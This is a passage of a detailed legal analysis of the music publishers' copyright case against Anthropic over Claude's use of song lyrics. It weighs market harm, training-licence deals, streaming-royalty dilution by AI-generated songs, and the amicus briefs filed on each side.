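Claude could replace many lookups without visibly changing the total. If licensed sites received 500 million lyric visits a month and Claude replaced 500,000 of them, traffic would fall by 0.1 per cent, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal variation. Steady traffic would suggest that any loss so far was small compared with the market, which would help Anthropic, but it would not prove that Claude had replaced no visits.

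Traffic could also stay flat despite a loss if it would otherwise have grown. A better study would compare songs that Claude recited with similar songs that it refused to recite, or follow the same songs before and after Anthropic strengthened its guardrails. If Claude had been diverting people, lookups of the songs it used to recite should have risen once it stopped. The researcher would need enough data on individual songs to detect a small change.

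Visits to lyric sites are also an imperfect measure of publishers' income. Google can show licensed lyrics on its own results page, so a site may lose visitors while the publisher still gets paid. A fall in visits would not by itself show that Claude caused it, since Google's features or another company's chatbot could have done so.

Even a good study of past traffic could not settle what would happen if the conduct became widespread, because it would measure the effect of one company's chatbot during a period when guardrails blocked at least some requests. Anthropic probably has the better evidence on harm so far, but the publishers are more persuasive about the harm that would follow if chatbots recited lyrics freely.

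The traffic analysis also has to be admissible. PayAuthors reports that the court scheduled the remaining motions about expert evidence for 30 October, nine days after the main hearing. If the court excluded its expert's evidence, Anthropic would have to rely more on its argument that lyrics are free online.

Proof of lost lyric lookups would count against training only if Judge Lee treats Claude's answers as an effect of training. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that he might take that approach, since he thought market harm would be easier to find if a model could recite the books it was trained on. If Judge Lee instead accepts Anthropic's argument that outputs are a separate use, lost lookups would matter only to the outputs.

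### Sheet music, samples and merchandise

The publishers make a similar argument about adaptations. Besides sheet music, karaoke and greeting cards, they license lyrics for samples, remixes, books and merchandise. They say Claude supplants these licences when it mixes their lyrics with other text. In *ComicMix*, the Ninth Circuit treated licensed adaptations as an important part of a copyright owner's market.

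Most commercial buyers would still need a licence to use lyrics they got from Claude. A company that prints a verse on a greeting card needs the publisher's permission whether it got the words from Claude or from a record sleeve. If it prints them without permission, the publisher can sue. The argument that Claude reduces sales is stronger for private use. A guitarist who gets a song's words and chords from Claude may no longer buy the sheet music, and no one is likely to notice. The publishers would need evidence of how often this happens and whether Claude's chords are good enough to use.

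### The market for training licences

The publishers also say that Anthropic should have paid to train on their lyrics, and that its refusal is destroying a developing market for training licences. This claimed loss does not depend on anything Claude writes. The publishers have licensed songs for training to several AI companies, including Udio, which makes a music generator, and Klay Vision, which is building an AI music platform. They also say that copyright owners of all kinds have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers.

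The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group, and seven other music organisations support the plaintiffs on this point. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) lists many of the deals. Boisvert's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026) reports that Warner and the song generator Suno also announced a licensing partnership in November 2025, and that Suno had begun training on licensed music under it by September 2026. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports a training licence between the AI company Sonilo and Symphonic, a distributor of independent music.

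| Announced or reported | Rights holders | AI licensee | Licensee's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Kobalt | ElevenLabs | AI music platform |
| October 2025 | Universal | Udio, Stability AI | Music generation tools |
| October 2025 | Publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner | Musixmatch | Lyrics and music data |
| November 2025 | Universal, Sony and Warner | Klay Vision | AI music platform |
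| November 2025 | Warner | Udio, Stability AI | Music generation tools |
| November 2025 | Warner | Suno | Song generator |
| January 2026 | Merlin, for independent labels | Udio | Music generation tools |
| November 2026 | Symphonic | Sonilo | AI music |

These deals make it hard to call the market for music training licences hypothetical. The publishers cite *Zillow*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated licences for a handful of photographs as evidence of a real market. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), which the group was still updating in October 2026, lists agreements for other kinds of work as well.

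It is less clear whether there is a market for licensing lyrics to train a general-purpose language model like Claude. Almost all the licensees in the table make music, so they have an obvious reason to want songs and may be paying for melodies and recordings as well as words. The Musixmatch deals concern lyrics, but Musixmatch is a lyrics company, not a developer of general-purpose language models. RIAA's closest comparisons come from outside music. OpenAI has licensed articles from the Associated Press, *Time* and *The Atlantic*, and Amazon has licensed the *New York Times*. The prices of those deals may also cover more than training, such as access to new articles or the right to show extracts.

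Some deals also followed lawsuits. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that Warner settled its lawsuit against Suno as part of their partnership, while Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. A company may pay to settle a lawsuit partly to avoid the risk of losing, so the payment doesn't establish that the law required a licence.

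RIAA puts the market for training data at more than $3 billion and writes that it could exceed $30 billion by 2034, but neither of the two estimates it cites exceeds $30 billion. One is $23.18 billion by 2034, and the other, from 2024, is close to $30 billion within a decade. Neither is an estimate for lyrics.

The growth in licensing also weakens part of the publishers' case. They need to show that a licensing market exists, but the more deals they sign, the harder it is to show that Anthropic is destroying it. They have to answer that the market would disappear if no developer needed permission. That is very likely true, but the argument raises a logical problem.

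### When a missing fee counts as harm

The publishers have lost a training fee only if Anthropic needed a licence, and Anthropic needed a licence only if its use was not fair. If the judge counts the missing fee as harm when deciding whether the use was fair, she assumes the answer. Every fair use defendant has failed to pay for something, so the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner under that reasoning. Lawyers call this the circularity problem, and the Ninth Circuit recognised it in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020).

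In January 2024, Anthropic argued that training on the lyrics "does not harm any cognizable market", meaning one that the law protects. According to PayAuthors, it still says the publishers cannot claim a market in training licences, and it relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, in which both judges refused to count lost training fees. Chhabria reasoned that an owner has no right to monopolise the market for licensing a transformative use.

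RIAA mainly replies that the market now exists. It relies on the Texaco case, which concerned photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, tried to avoid circularity in that case by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling licences for photocopying, so the court counted the fees Texaco had not paid. RIAA says the cases AI companies cite, including *Tresóna*, involved speculative markets.

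This answers the objection that the market is theoretical, but not the rulings of Alsup and Chhabria, who held that owners were not entitled to these fees even if a market existed or could develop. RIAA also understates one of the cases against it, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead. RIAA says the archive failed to show any market, but the archive had offered the book's publisher a licence, and the Second Circuit still refused to count the lost fee as market harm because the use was transformative.

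RIAA's stronger argument is that Chhabria assumed the purpose was transformative. If Judge Lee decides under *Warhol* that Anthropic's purpose was much the same as a lyrics site's, there is no reason to exclude the lost licence fee. Bibas reached that result in *Ross*, although he had left market harm to a jury in 2023, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts. The law professor Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) observes that the fourth factor carried substantial weight in the later ruling. The Third Circuit's emphasis on direct competition helps the publishers less with a licence fee that is separate from any competing product.

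The Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, took a middle position in a May 2025 report, saying that unlicensed training is harder to defend where developers can obtain licences. Its view does not bind Judge Lee. Anthropic had told the Office in 2023 that compulsory licensing would leave developers unable to use most works. RIAA answers that streaming services already license millions of recordings. That is a good answer for music, where a few large companies control much of the repertoire, but not for billions of web pages whose authors no developer could trace.

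In 2025 the judge pointed out this circularity, writing that the publishers wanted her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether training was fair use (Brittain, 2025). She will now have to decide that first. If she finds training highly transformative, the training deals probably won't help the publishers much. The publishers will already have won the most important part of the argument if she finds that training served the same purpose as licensed lyrics.

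The deals could matter most if she finds the training only modestly transformative. RIAA cites *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), in which the Second Circuit accepted that a searchable database of television broadcasts was somewhat transformative but still counted the licence fees Fox had lost. But TVEyes' customers could watch Fox's programmes in clips of up to ten minutes, so the case is closer to the lyrics in Claude's answers than to copies used only in training.

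## Testing the claim that AI-written songs dilute the market

Claude can also write new songs. A new lyric that copies no one's wording doesn't infringe, but the publishers say such lyrics harm them anyway. Under their theory of market dilution, a model can write so many competing lyrics that human songwriters earn less, even if none resembles a particular human lyric. On this theory, the copying happens during training, and the harm comes from what the trained model can then produce.

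The dilution theory matters to the publishers because better guardrails can't prevent the harm it describes. Anthropic can stop Claude from reciting "American Pie", but a filter that checks for existing lyrics won't block a new song.

### Where the theory comes from

The US Copyright Office set out the theory in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on AI training. The Office noted that the fourth factor covers "any 'effect' upon the potential market" and that the statute doesn't limit this to the effect of similar copies. RIAA quotes the "any 'effect'" wording in its brief. The Office also warned that the speed and scale of AI writing "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of work in the training data. If thousands of AI romance novels went on sale, for example, people would probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model had trained on, and would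 have more trouble finding them.

Judge Chhabria considered the idea the next month in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought disputes over generative AI differed from every earlier fair use dispute because one person could use a model to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. New books on the same subject or in the same genre could take sales from the originals or make them harder to find in online shops, and authors would then have less reason to write. For the same reason, he rejected Judge Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write. He predicted that dilution would "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the case.

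Neither Judge Chhabria's opinion nor the Copyright Office's report binds Judge Lee. Chhabria did not need his remarks about stronger cases to rule for Meta, and Lee will follow the report only as far as she finds its reasoning persuasive. Concord Music Group writes that the Office reached "the same conclusion" as Chhabria, but the Office described a risk, while Chhabria made a prediction. Neither found that AI had diluted a particular market.

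Some of Anthropic's supporters, including the law firm Schaerr Jaffe in its brief, argue that market dilution doesn't count as a harm under copyright law. If Judge Lee disagrees, she will still need facts about songs.

Chhabria also expected dilution to hurt some authors more than others. He doubted that AI novels would do much to the sales of Agatha Christie's books, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The songs in the lawsuit include "What a Wonderful World" and "American Pie", and someone who wants to hear one of those is unlikely to settle for an unknown song with similar themes. By his reasoning, the best-known songs in the lawsuit should be among the least exposed to dilution. That reasoning may not carry over to streaming, though, because streaming services don't pay for songs the way shops pay for books.

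### How AI songs can lower a streaming royalty

An AI novel reduces a human author's income only if someone buys it instead of the author's book. Streaming services such as Spotify, however, divide a pool of royalties among music owners according to each owner's share of all plays, so every play of an AI song reduces everyone else's share.

Suppose a service has a fixed pool of $1,000,000 for a month in which subscribers play human songs 100 million times. Each play earns one cent. AI songs then get a million plays, which may add to the plays of human songs or replace some of them.

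| | Plays of human songs | Plays of AI songs | Paid to human rightsholders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 100 million | 0 | $1,000,000 | None |
| AI songs add plays | 100 million | 1 million | $990,099 | $9,901 |
| AI songs replace plays | 99 million | 1 million | $990,000 | $10,000 |

The two losses are almost the same, even though in the first case no one played a human song less often. With a fixed pool, the loss depends on the share of plays that goes to AI songs, which is just under 1 per cent in one case and exactly 1 per cent in the other. Fans could play "American Pie" as often as ever and it would still earn slightly less each time, so the theory works better for music than for books.

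Anthropic can object that fair use isn't concerned with losses like the $9,901, because no listener chose an AI song over a human one. The loss comes from the formula in the services' contracts. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the songs that subscriber played, people who never played AI songs would contribute nothing to the makers of those songs. The publishers can reply that the fourth factor also covers the value of a work, and that a song's value depends on how services actually pay for it. Neither argument is obviously right, and *Kadrey* doesn't help much because it was about books.

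The example also simplifies the payments. A real pool grows when people subscribe, so AI songs that attracted new customers could offset part of the loss. Services also pay separately for recordings and compositions, and they pay less for compositions. A publisher whose songs received a fifth of the human plays would lose about a fifth of the compositions' share of the $9,901, and this lawsuit concerns only the lyrics of those compositions.

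### How much AI music people play

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes figures for both uploads and listening. The company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything delivered to it on peak days. Deezer announcements that RIAA cites put the daily figure at just over 30,000 in September 2025 and just over 50,000 that November.

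Fully AI-generated tracks account for a much smaller share of listening, between 1 and 3 per cent of plays on Deezer, Wendel reports. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers' March motion cited Deezer's estimate for January 2026, which was over 60,000 such tracks uploaded a day and 3 per cent of plays. Daily uploads have therefore risen by about half since January, while the share of plays has not risen.

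Most of those plays don't represent people listening. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from the royalty calculation. If the 2025 fraud rate still holds and Deezer catches all of the fraud, AI songs would receive only about $1,500 to $4,600 from a pool of $1,000,000, compared with $10,000 to $30,000 without the exclusion.

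Undetected fraud would still cost songwriters money, and other services may catch less of it. But this is an unusual kind of competition, because the tracks don't attract listeners. The lyrics matter very little when a computer program is playing the tracks, since an instrumental would work just as well.

Deezer's low estimate of listening is more believable because the company licenses its detection software to other companies, and so benefits if the industry takes AI music seriously. But Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so a service that recommended them freely would probably record more plays. Some other services have also acted against these tracks. According to RIAA, Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed millions of "spammy" tracks, and acknowledged that such tracks can dilute the royalty pool.

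*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had none. But the 57 per cent includes people with one AI track among several hundred songs, who add almost nothing to AI music's share of plays. In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. This is useful evidence of public opinion, but the respondents had no special knowledge of what songwriters earn.

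### Did the lyrics come from Claude?

Even a clear loss across the industry would not by itself count against Anthropic. To connect the loss to the copying in this case, the evidence would have to show three things:

1. Claude wrote the lyrics of the competing songs.
2. Training on song lyrics made it possible for Claude to write them.
3. The publishers in this lawsuit lost money because of those songs, or would lose it if such training became widespread.

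Deezer's figures provide very little information about Claude, because its software detects the sound of music generators such as Suno and Udio, while Claude writes the lyrics. Anyone releasing a lyric by Claude has to sing it or put it into a music generator, and the software doesn't identify who wrote the words in either case.

Music generators don't need Claude to supply lyrics. RIAA points out that some products, such as Suno, write lyrics and make the recording in a single process, and it cites this to show that AI lyrics reach listeners. But if Suno's users get their lyrics within Suno, those songs compete with human songwriters whether or not Anthropic trained on lyrics. RIAA also cites an investor presentation, reported by Billboard, according to which Suno's users create as many songs every two weeks as there are in Spotify's entire catalogue. At that rate, most of the songs probably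 never reach a streaming service, since Deezer receives fewer than 90,000 AI tracks a day from all sources.

Deezer's figures include many songs that may have no connection with Claude, and they omit some that would help the publishers, such as any in which a human singer and band perform a lyric by Claude. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

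In a passage quoted by Complete Music Update, the publishers write that "Claude is being used to proliferate AI-generated song lyrics in huge numbers" and that songs made with "tools like Claude" are saturating streaming services and climbing the Billboard charts. The second claim is about AI in general, and both claims could be true even if Claude wrote the lyrics for very few of the songs on streaming services.

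The charts raise a similar problem. RIAA relies on a November 2025 Billboard article about AI acts that had appeared on the magazine's charts. The article shows that some AI recordings find an audience, but an AI recording can have human lyrics. Xania Monet, an AI singer who reached several Billboard charts in 2025, sings lyrics by her creator, the poet Telisha Jones. A song can also enter some of Billboard's many specialised charts with modest sales or airplay. According to the website AI Musicpreneur, the ten leading AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world. If those rankings are right, even the most successful AI acts were a very small part of the market.

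Anthropic's records of Claude's conversations could provide much better evidence. An expert could take a representative sample, pick out the new lyrics, and search databases such as LyricFind and Musixmatch for released songs with the same words. A few hundred matches, with the number of plays for each, would be more useful to Judge Lee than any industry-wide total. The expert would also have to allow for requests that never competed with a songwriter, because many people who ask for a song want it for a birthday party or a classroom and would not have paid anyone to write it.

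### Did training on lyrics make them possible?

Section 107 directs the judge to consider the effect of "the use", which here is Anthropic's copying of lyrics. If Claude would have written much the same songs without that copying, the copying did not cause the harm, however many songs Claude writes.

Whether copying the lyrics diluted the market depends on what the judge imagines removing from the training data. If Anthropic had left out only the 499 works in the lawsuit, Claude would almost certainly write songs just as well. According to MLex, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that any single piece of training data has a marginal effect. This is probably true, which would mean that no songwriter could ever trace a competing lyric to the copying of one song.

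The publishers have a good reply, because the rule about widespread conduct lets the judge consider the copying of lyrics in general. RIAA makes this broader argument when it says the competing works could not exist "but for such copying". Claude would probably write worse lyrics if it had never seen a modern one.

It isn't clear how much worse Claude's songs would be if it hadn't been trained on copyrighted lyrics. Claude could still learn rhyme and metre from poetry, verses and choruses from songs old enough to be out of copyright, and much about current styles from reviews and interviews. Researchers could test this by training two smaller models that differ only in whether their data includes copyrighted lyrics, then asking songwriters or music buyers to judge the results without knowing which model wrote what. If people could barely tell the two apart, the dilution claim would be much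 weaker. A large difference would help the publishers considerably, and would also weaken Anthropic's claim that lyrics were merely a by-product of collecting web text.

The publishers' dilution claim is also harder to sustain because they have licensed songs for AI training to companies such as Udio, whose users also make new music. A licensed model can flood a streaming service as easily as an unlicensed one, so permission doesn't prevent dilution. A licence only pays the publishers for it, and the argument then depends again on whether the law entitles them to training fees. They can fairly answer that an owner may agree to compete with its own songs on terms it has negotiated. But at least for an owner willing to license, dilution looks less like a harm separate from the loss of those fees.

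### Did these publishers lose by it?

On 6 March 2026, seventeen days before the publishers filed their motion, Universal Music Group's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors on a call that there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for the company's revenue. Complete Music Update reports that Anthropic quotes this remark in its brief. According to McBrearty (2026), in *Record Business Dilution Theory*, Nash also put AI-generated content at less than half a percent of organic consumption and said that people had "massively over-extrapolated" the case for dilution from a few anecdotes.

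Nash's figure fits Deezer's quite well. If between 1 and 3 per cent of plays are of AI tracks and up to 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays. The two companies may define or count AI music differently, so the match could be partly coincidence. But a record company and a streaming service with opposite incentives to raise alarm about AI music both describe genuine listening to it as very small.

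The statement is awkward for Universal, which had told a court something different. Its June 2024 complaint against Suno said that new AI works would "substantially dilute the royalty pools" that pay artists, according to The National Law Review. Universal had an incentive to sound reassuring to investors and alarmed in court. But companies can face serious legal consequences for misleading investors, so Judge Lee has good reason to give Nash's words some weight.

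But they prove less than Anthropic suggests. A company with revenue in the billions can lose millions without the loss being material to investors. Nash was also speaking for all of Universal, which earns money from recordings as well as publishing, and not for Concord or ABKCO. He was describing what the company had seen so far, while the complaint against Suno was largely a warning about the future, so the two statements are less contradictory than they first appear.

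In their August reply, the publishers rely on the same difference between present and future losses. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue that it is enough that such copying would probably harm the market if other companies did it too, and they cite the AI songs already on streaming services and in the charts. This is a sound reading of the fourth factor, and under it Universal's current revenue can't settle whether the copying harms the market.

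Several companies offer public song generators, and Deezer receives tens of thousands of AI-generated songs every day, yet the effect on Universal was still too small to be material. The publishers therefore have to explain what will change. Models may write better songs, streaming services may stop restricting AI tracks, or listeners may stop caring who made a song. In a 2025 test for Deezer and Ipsos, 97 per cent of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music after hearing two AI songs and one real one. That suggests sound quality will not protect human musicians for long, although the test covered only three songs and didn't examine the lyrics separately.

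Forecast losses are much larger than any measured so far. Wendel and RIAA both cite a December 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which put nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in the question because its members collect money for songwriters, and revenue that is at risk may not be lost. If genuine listening to AI music is still below half a percent, it would have to grow very quickly to do damage on that scale within two years.

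The publishers also quote interviews that Anthropic conducted with creative professionals, using Claude as the interviewer. Some feared that AI tools would "infinitely generate new music" or cause "streaming platform saturation". It's embarrassing for Anthropic that its own users say this, and their worries deserve attention because they know their trades. But these were predictions, and the quoted remarks include no figures for lost work. The interviews also show why it is hard to separate AI songs from human ones. If a professional songwriter gets a rhyme from Claude and finishes the song, the royalties go to the songwriter, who may be signed to one of these publishers.

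A related argument is that a flood of AI songs will crowd out emerging songwriters, the danger Chhabria described with his example of the next Agatha Christie. This may well be the most serious danger for music as a whole, but it is less relevant to this lawsuit. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the works Anthropic copied, and the songwriters who would be crowded out did not write the 499 songs in the case. The publishers could argue that they will have fewer new songs to publish, but that would hurt their business without reducing the value of those 499 songs.

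Complete Music Update also quotes Anthropic as saying that the publishers "have not met their burden to show undisputed market harm". On dilution, that is a strong answer to the publishers' motion, because a reasonable jury could conclude from Nash's statement that no significant harm had occurred. It helps Anthropic's own motion less. Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use, and AI uploads to Deezer have nearly tripled in thirteen months, so a jury could reasonably think the losses are still to come. Judge Lee could still reject the dilution claim without a trial if the publishers have no evidence connecting those uploads to Claude.

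## Weighing the briefs from music, publishing and technology groups

If the publishers' evidence of dilution holds up, Judge Lee must decide whether dilution counts as harm under copyright law. Six groups of outsiders, known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), have sent her briefs. Each group favors one side, and five of them address the dilution question at length.

Amicus briefs have a limited role in a trial court. Federal appeals courts have a rule about them, but trial courts don't, so each judge decides whether to accept them. The music groups' law firm, Pryor Cashman, asked the court to accept theirs. An amicus can point to a precedent, explain an industry, or warn how a ruling would affect people outside the case. It can't bring a claim, question a witness or appeal, and its assertions aren't evidence. Judge Lee may use a published study to understand how language models work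 or what a legal rule would do. But at summary judgment, Anthropic has to use the record in the case to show why it collected lyrics, and the publishers have to use it to show how Claude harmed them.

### Who signed, and what they have at stake

Two briefs support the publishers, both stamped by the court on 30 March 2026. Eight music organisations signed one of them: the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), the American Association of Independent Music, SoundExchange, Songwriters of North America, the Black Music Action Coalition, the Music Artists Coalition and the Artist Rights Alliance. In their *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026), the groups disclose that some of the plaintiffs or their affiliates belong to the RIAA and the NMPA, and that only the groups, their members and their lawyers paid for the brief. This leaves open whether the plaintiffs,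 as members, helped to pay.

The other brief comes from the Association of American Publishers (AAP), the News/Media Alliance (N/MA), the scientific publishers' association STM, and the Authors Guild. They say no party funded it. They are concerned about how a ruling on lyrics would affect books, journals and newspapers. *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) warns that a win for Anthropic could destroy their market for AI licences. N/MA takes part in that market by offering its members licensing arrangements with the AI companies Bria and ProRata.ai.

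The four briefs for Anthropic date from 27 April, two days before the news reports about them. Weld (2026), in *Tech Groups Urge Court To Find AI Training Is Fair Use*, counted five technology industry groups across two briefs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), AI Progress and NetChoice signed one, and Chamber of Progress and Engine signed the other.

Anthropic has belonged to one of these groups, AI Progress. The group's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists Anthropic as a member, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) has no section on membership or funding, although the groups may have given those details in the request that accompanied the brief.

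In *‘Progressive’ Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, Dayen (2025) reports that most of the biggest technology platforms support Chamber of Progress, and that the group urged the Trump administration to intervene in copyright cases against AI companies. Engine speaks for start-ups. The two groups' main argument, according to their lawyers, Constantine Cannon (2026), is that copyright protects individual creations, so the publishers would turn it into "an anti-competition law" by seeking protection from all AI-written lyrics.

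The last two briefs come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation with more than 30,000 members, and from the law professors Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet. Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Copyright Law Professors (2026) both state that no party wrote or paid for them. The professors say they have no direct interest in the outcome, but Lee has a scholarly interest because he has published two articles that make many of the same arguments, and their brief cites both repeatedly.

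The six briefs represent fewer than six independent opinions. AI Progress, CCIA and Engine also signed TechNet et al.'s *Brief of TechNet, AI Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), which supported Anthropic in *Bartz*. In August 2026, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice filed a brief with nearly the same headings in the Mosaic LLM litigation, another copyright case about AI training. Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) filed a joint brief in that case. Among the publishers' supporters, the RIAA, the NMPA and the AAP had already joined the lyrics case as amici in 2024, according to Justia's docket.

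Anthropic's supporters also had the advantage of filing second. They had four weeks to answer the briefs on the other side, and EFF responds to them by name. If the publishers' supporters don't rebut one of those answers, that is because they had already filed.

### Whether the law counts dilution

Both sides quote the same phrase from *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998), in which the Second Circuit defined the relevant harm as usurping a market that "properly belongs to the copyright-holder". They disagree about how much of the market belongs to a songwriter. Anthropic's supporters would limit the songwriter's share to the market for the song's own words and adaptations of them. The music groups would also count as harm any income the song loses to new songs that a developer's copying made possible.

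Lee and Tushnet argue that the Constitution settles the matter because it lets Congress give authors exclusive rights only in "their respective writings". Nobody can own the country ballad or the rap song as a form. A new lyric by Claude that copies no one's wording shares at most a genre with "American Pie". In their view, a judge who treats competition from that lyric as harm is giving songwriters control of a genre. They compare *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures* (2026). The studio had based *Top Gun* on a magazine article, and the journalist's heirs sued over the sequel. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the studio because the sequel and the article shared facts and ideas but no protected expression.

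This argument conflates what infringes with what counts as harm. *Yonay* was about whether a film infringed, and nobody claims that Claude's new lyrics do. The publishers say Anthropic infringed when it copied whole songs for training, and their dilution claim concerns the consequences of that copying. RIAA and the other music groups had already made this point in response to an article Lee published in February. If they are right, anyone may still write a country ballad, and so may Claude if its developer had permission to use the lyrics it trained on.

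The answer addresses the fear that someone could own a genre, but it doesn't show that every consequence of copying counts. Under *Campbell*, sales lost to a parody don't count, even though the parodist copied the song. The music groups treat parody as a special case, because a parodist comments on the original and Claude doesn't. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice read the rule more broadly. They cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about software code that Google copied for its Android phones. In that case, the Court told judges to consider the source of a loss and the public benefits of the copying, as well as the amount lost.

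*Sega v. Accolade* is a better precedent for Anthropic because it binds Judge Lee and involved competing creative works. Accolade copied Sega's software to sell its own games for Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit distinguished copying that takes a particular work's sales from copying that merely helps the copier "enter the market for works of the same type". But it also observed that players usually buy more than one game and that Sega's loss was probably minor. Judge Lee could read the case as a rule that lawful competition never counts as market harm, or as a finding that Accolade's competition did Sega little damage. The music groups argue that the case differs because Accolade wanted functional code, whereas Anthropic copied highly expressive lyrics.

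The Third Circuit's September ruling against Ross, issued after all six groups had filed, helps the publishers. The court relied on competition from a product whose users never saw the headnotes Ross had copied, which makes it harder to argue that only infringing outputs can cause harm. But Ross was a single company competing for Westlaw's customers, which is quite different from a general flood of songs.

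CCIA and its co-signatories offer a good test of the dilution theory. Suppose an author writes a children's book about a trip to the zoo, and no model is ever trained on it. People then use a model to write popular books about zoos, and the author's sales fall. An author whose zoo book was in the training data would lose sales in the same way. The groups argue that a theory of harm must be wrong if it doesn't distinguish between these two authors.

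The example proves less than they claim. The first author can't sue because no one copied their book, but the second author's loss can still be real. The example does expose a problem with causation, because if both authors lose the same amount, copying the second author's book made no difference to the loss. The publishers again answer with the rule about widespread conduct, which lets them rely on the copying of lyrics in general.

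Anthropic's supporters also invoke the First Amendment. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court held that copyright law normally needs no separate free speech review, because fair use and the freedom to reuse ideas already protect speakers. Courts must conduct that review if the law departs from those traditional limits. The professors say that recognizing dilution would be such a departure. They also say it would discriminate by subject, because it targets song lyrics, and by speaker, because it counts songs against people only if they used AI. They mention Chief Justice John Roberts's son, who made a song with AI. The publishers' example of a song written with Claude is a YouTube video with about 31,000 views, and its maker was presumably exercising free speech as well.

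A ruling against fair use would bind Anthropic but wouldn't forbid anyone to write or publish a song. The publishers' motion asks for rulings on infringement and fair use, not for an order against new lyrics. *Eldred* says the First Amendment protects the freedom to make one's own speech but gives less protection to people who want to use other people's. Anthropic's users can rely on the first point, but Anthropic's copying of 499 songs looks more like using other people's speech. The professors' best argument is indirect. If Anthropic had to withdraw Claude or severely limit it, users would lose a tool for lawful speech. How much they would lose depends on whether Anthropic could get licences or retrain Claude.

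The professors also overstate their support. They write that Judge Alsup called the dilution theory "unthinkable" in *Bartz*, but he used that word for charging people each time they draw on what they have read. He rejected the complaint about competing books in milder terms. Both the professors and EFF rely on a treatise by William Patry that calls dilution unprecedented. Patry spent years as a senior copyright lawyer at Google.

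Anthropic's supporters probably have the better legal argument in the Ninth Circuit because of *Sega* and *Sony v. Connectix*. In *Connectix*, the court accepted that a lawful rival to the PlayStation might cost Sony some money. The constitutional argument adds less than its prominence in the briefs suggests.

### Human authorship and *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

In their March motion, the publishers argue that training Claude defeats the purpose of fair use. They say that copyright exists to encourage human authors and that only people respond to the money it offers. They cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with the Copyright Office and named his software as its sole author.

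*Thaler* gives the publishers little support. As CCIA and its co-signatories reply, the court decided who can be the author of a finished picture; it did not decide what a developer may copy to train a model. The court also wrote that requiring a human author does not rule out protecting work that people make with AI. Neither brief on the publishers' side relies on the case.

EFF has the strongest reply to the wider argument. Courts have found fair use for image search engines and plagiarism detection software, neither of which helps a human author produce a copyrightable work. If encouraging authors were the test, the Ninth Circuit would probably have decided its search engine cases the other way. The professors add that in *Golan v. Holder* (2012) the Supreme Court described copyright's goal as spreading knowledge as well as creating it, and said that not every copyright provision has to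 induce new works.

Anthropic's supporters, in turn, overstate the user's role when they compare Claude to a camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. CCIA and its co-signatories conclude that the user always controls the creative decisions. That is true of a songwriter who rejects ten of Claude's verses and rewrites the eleventh, but someone who types "write a sad song about rain" decides very little. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't make a person the author of the result.

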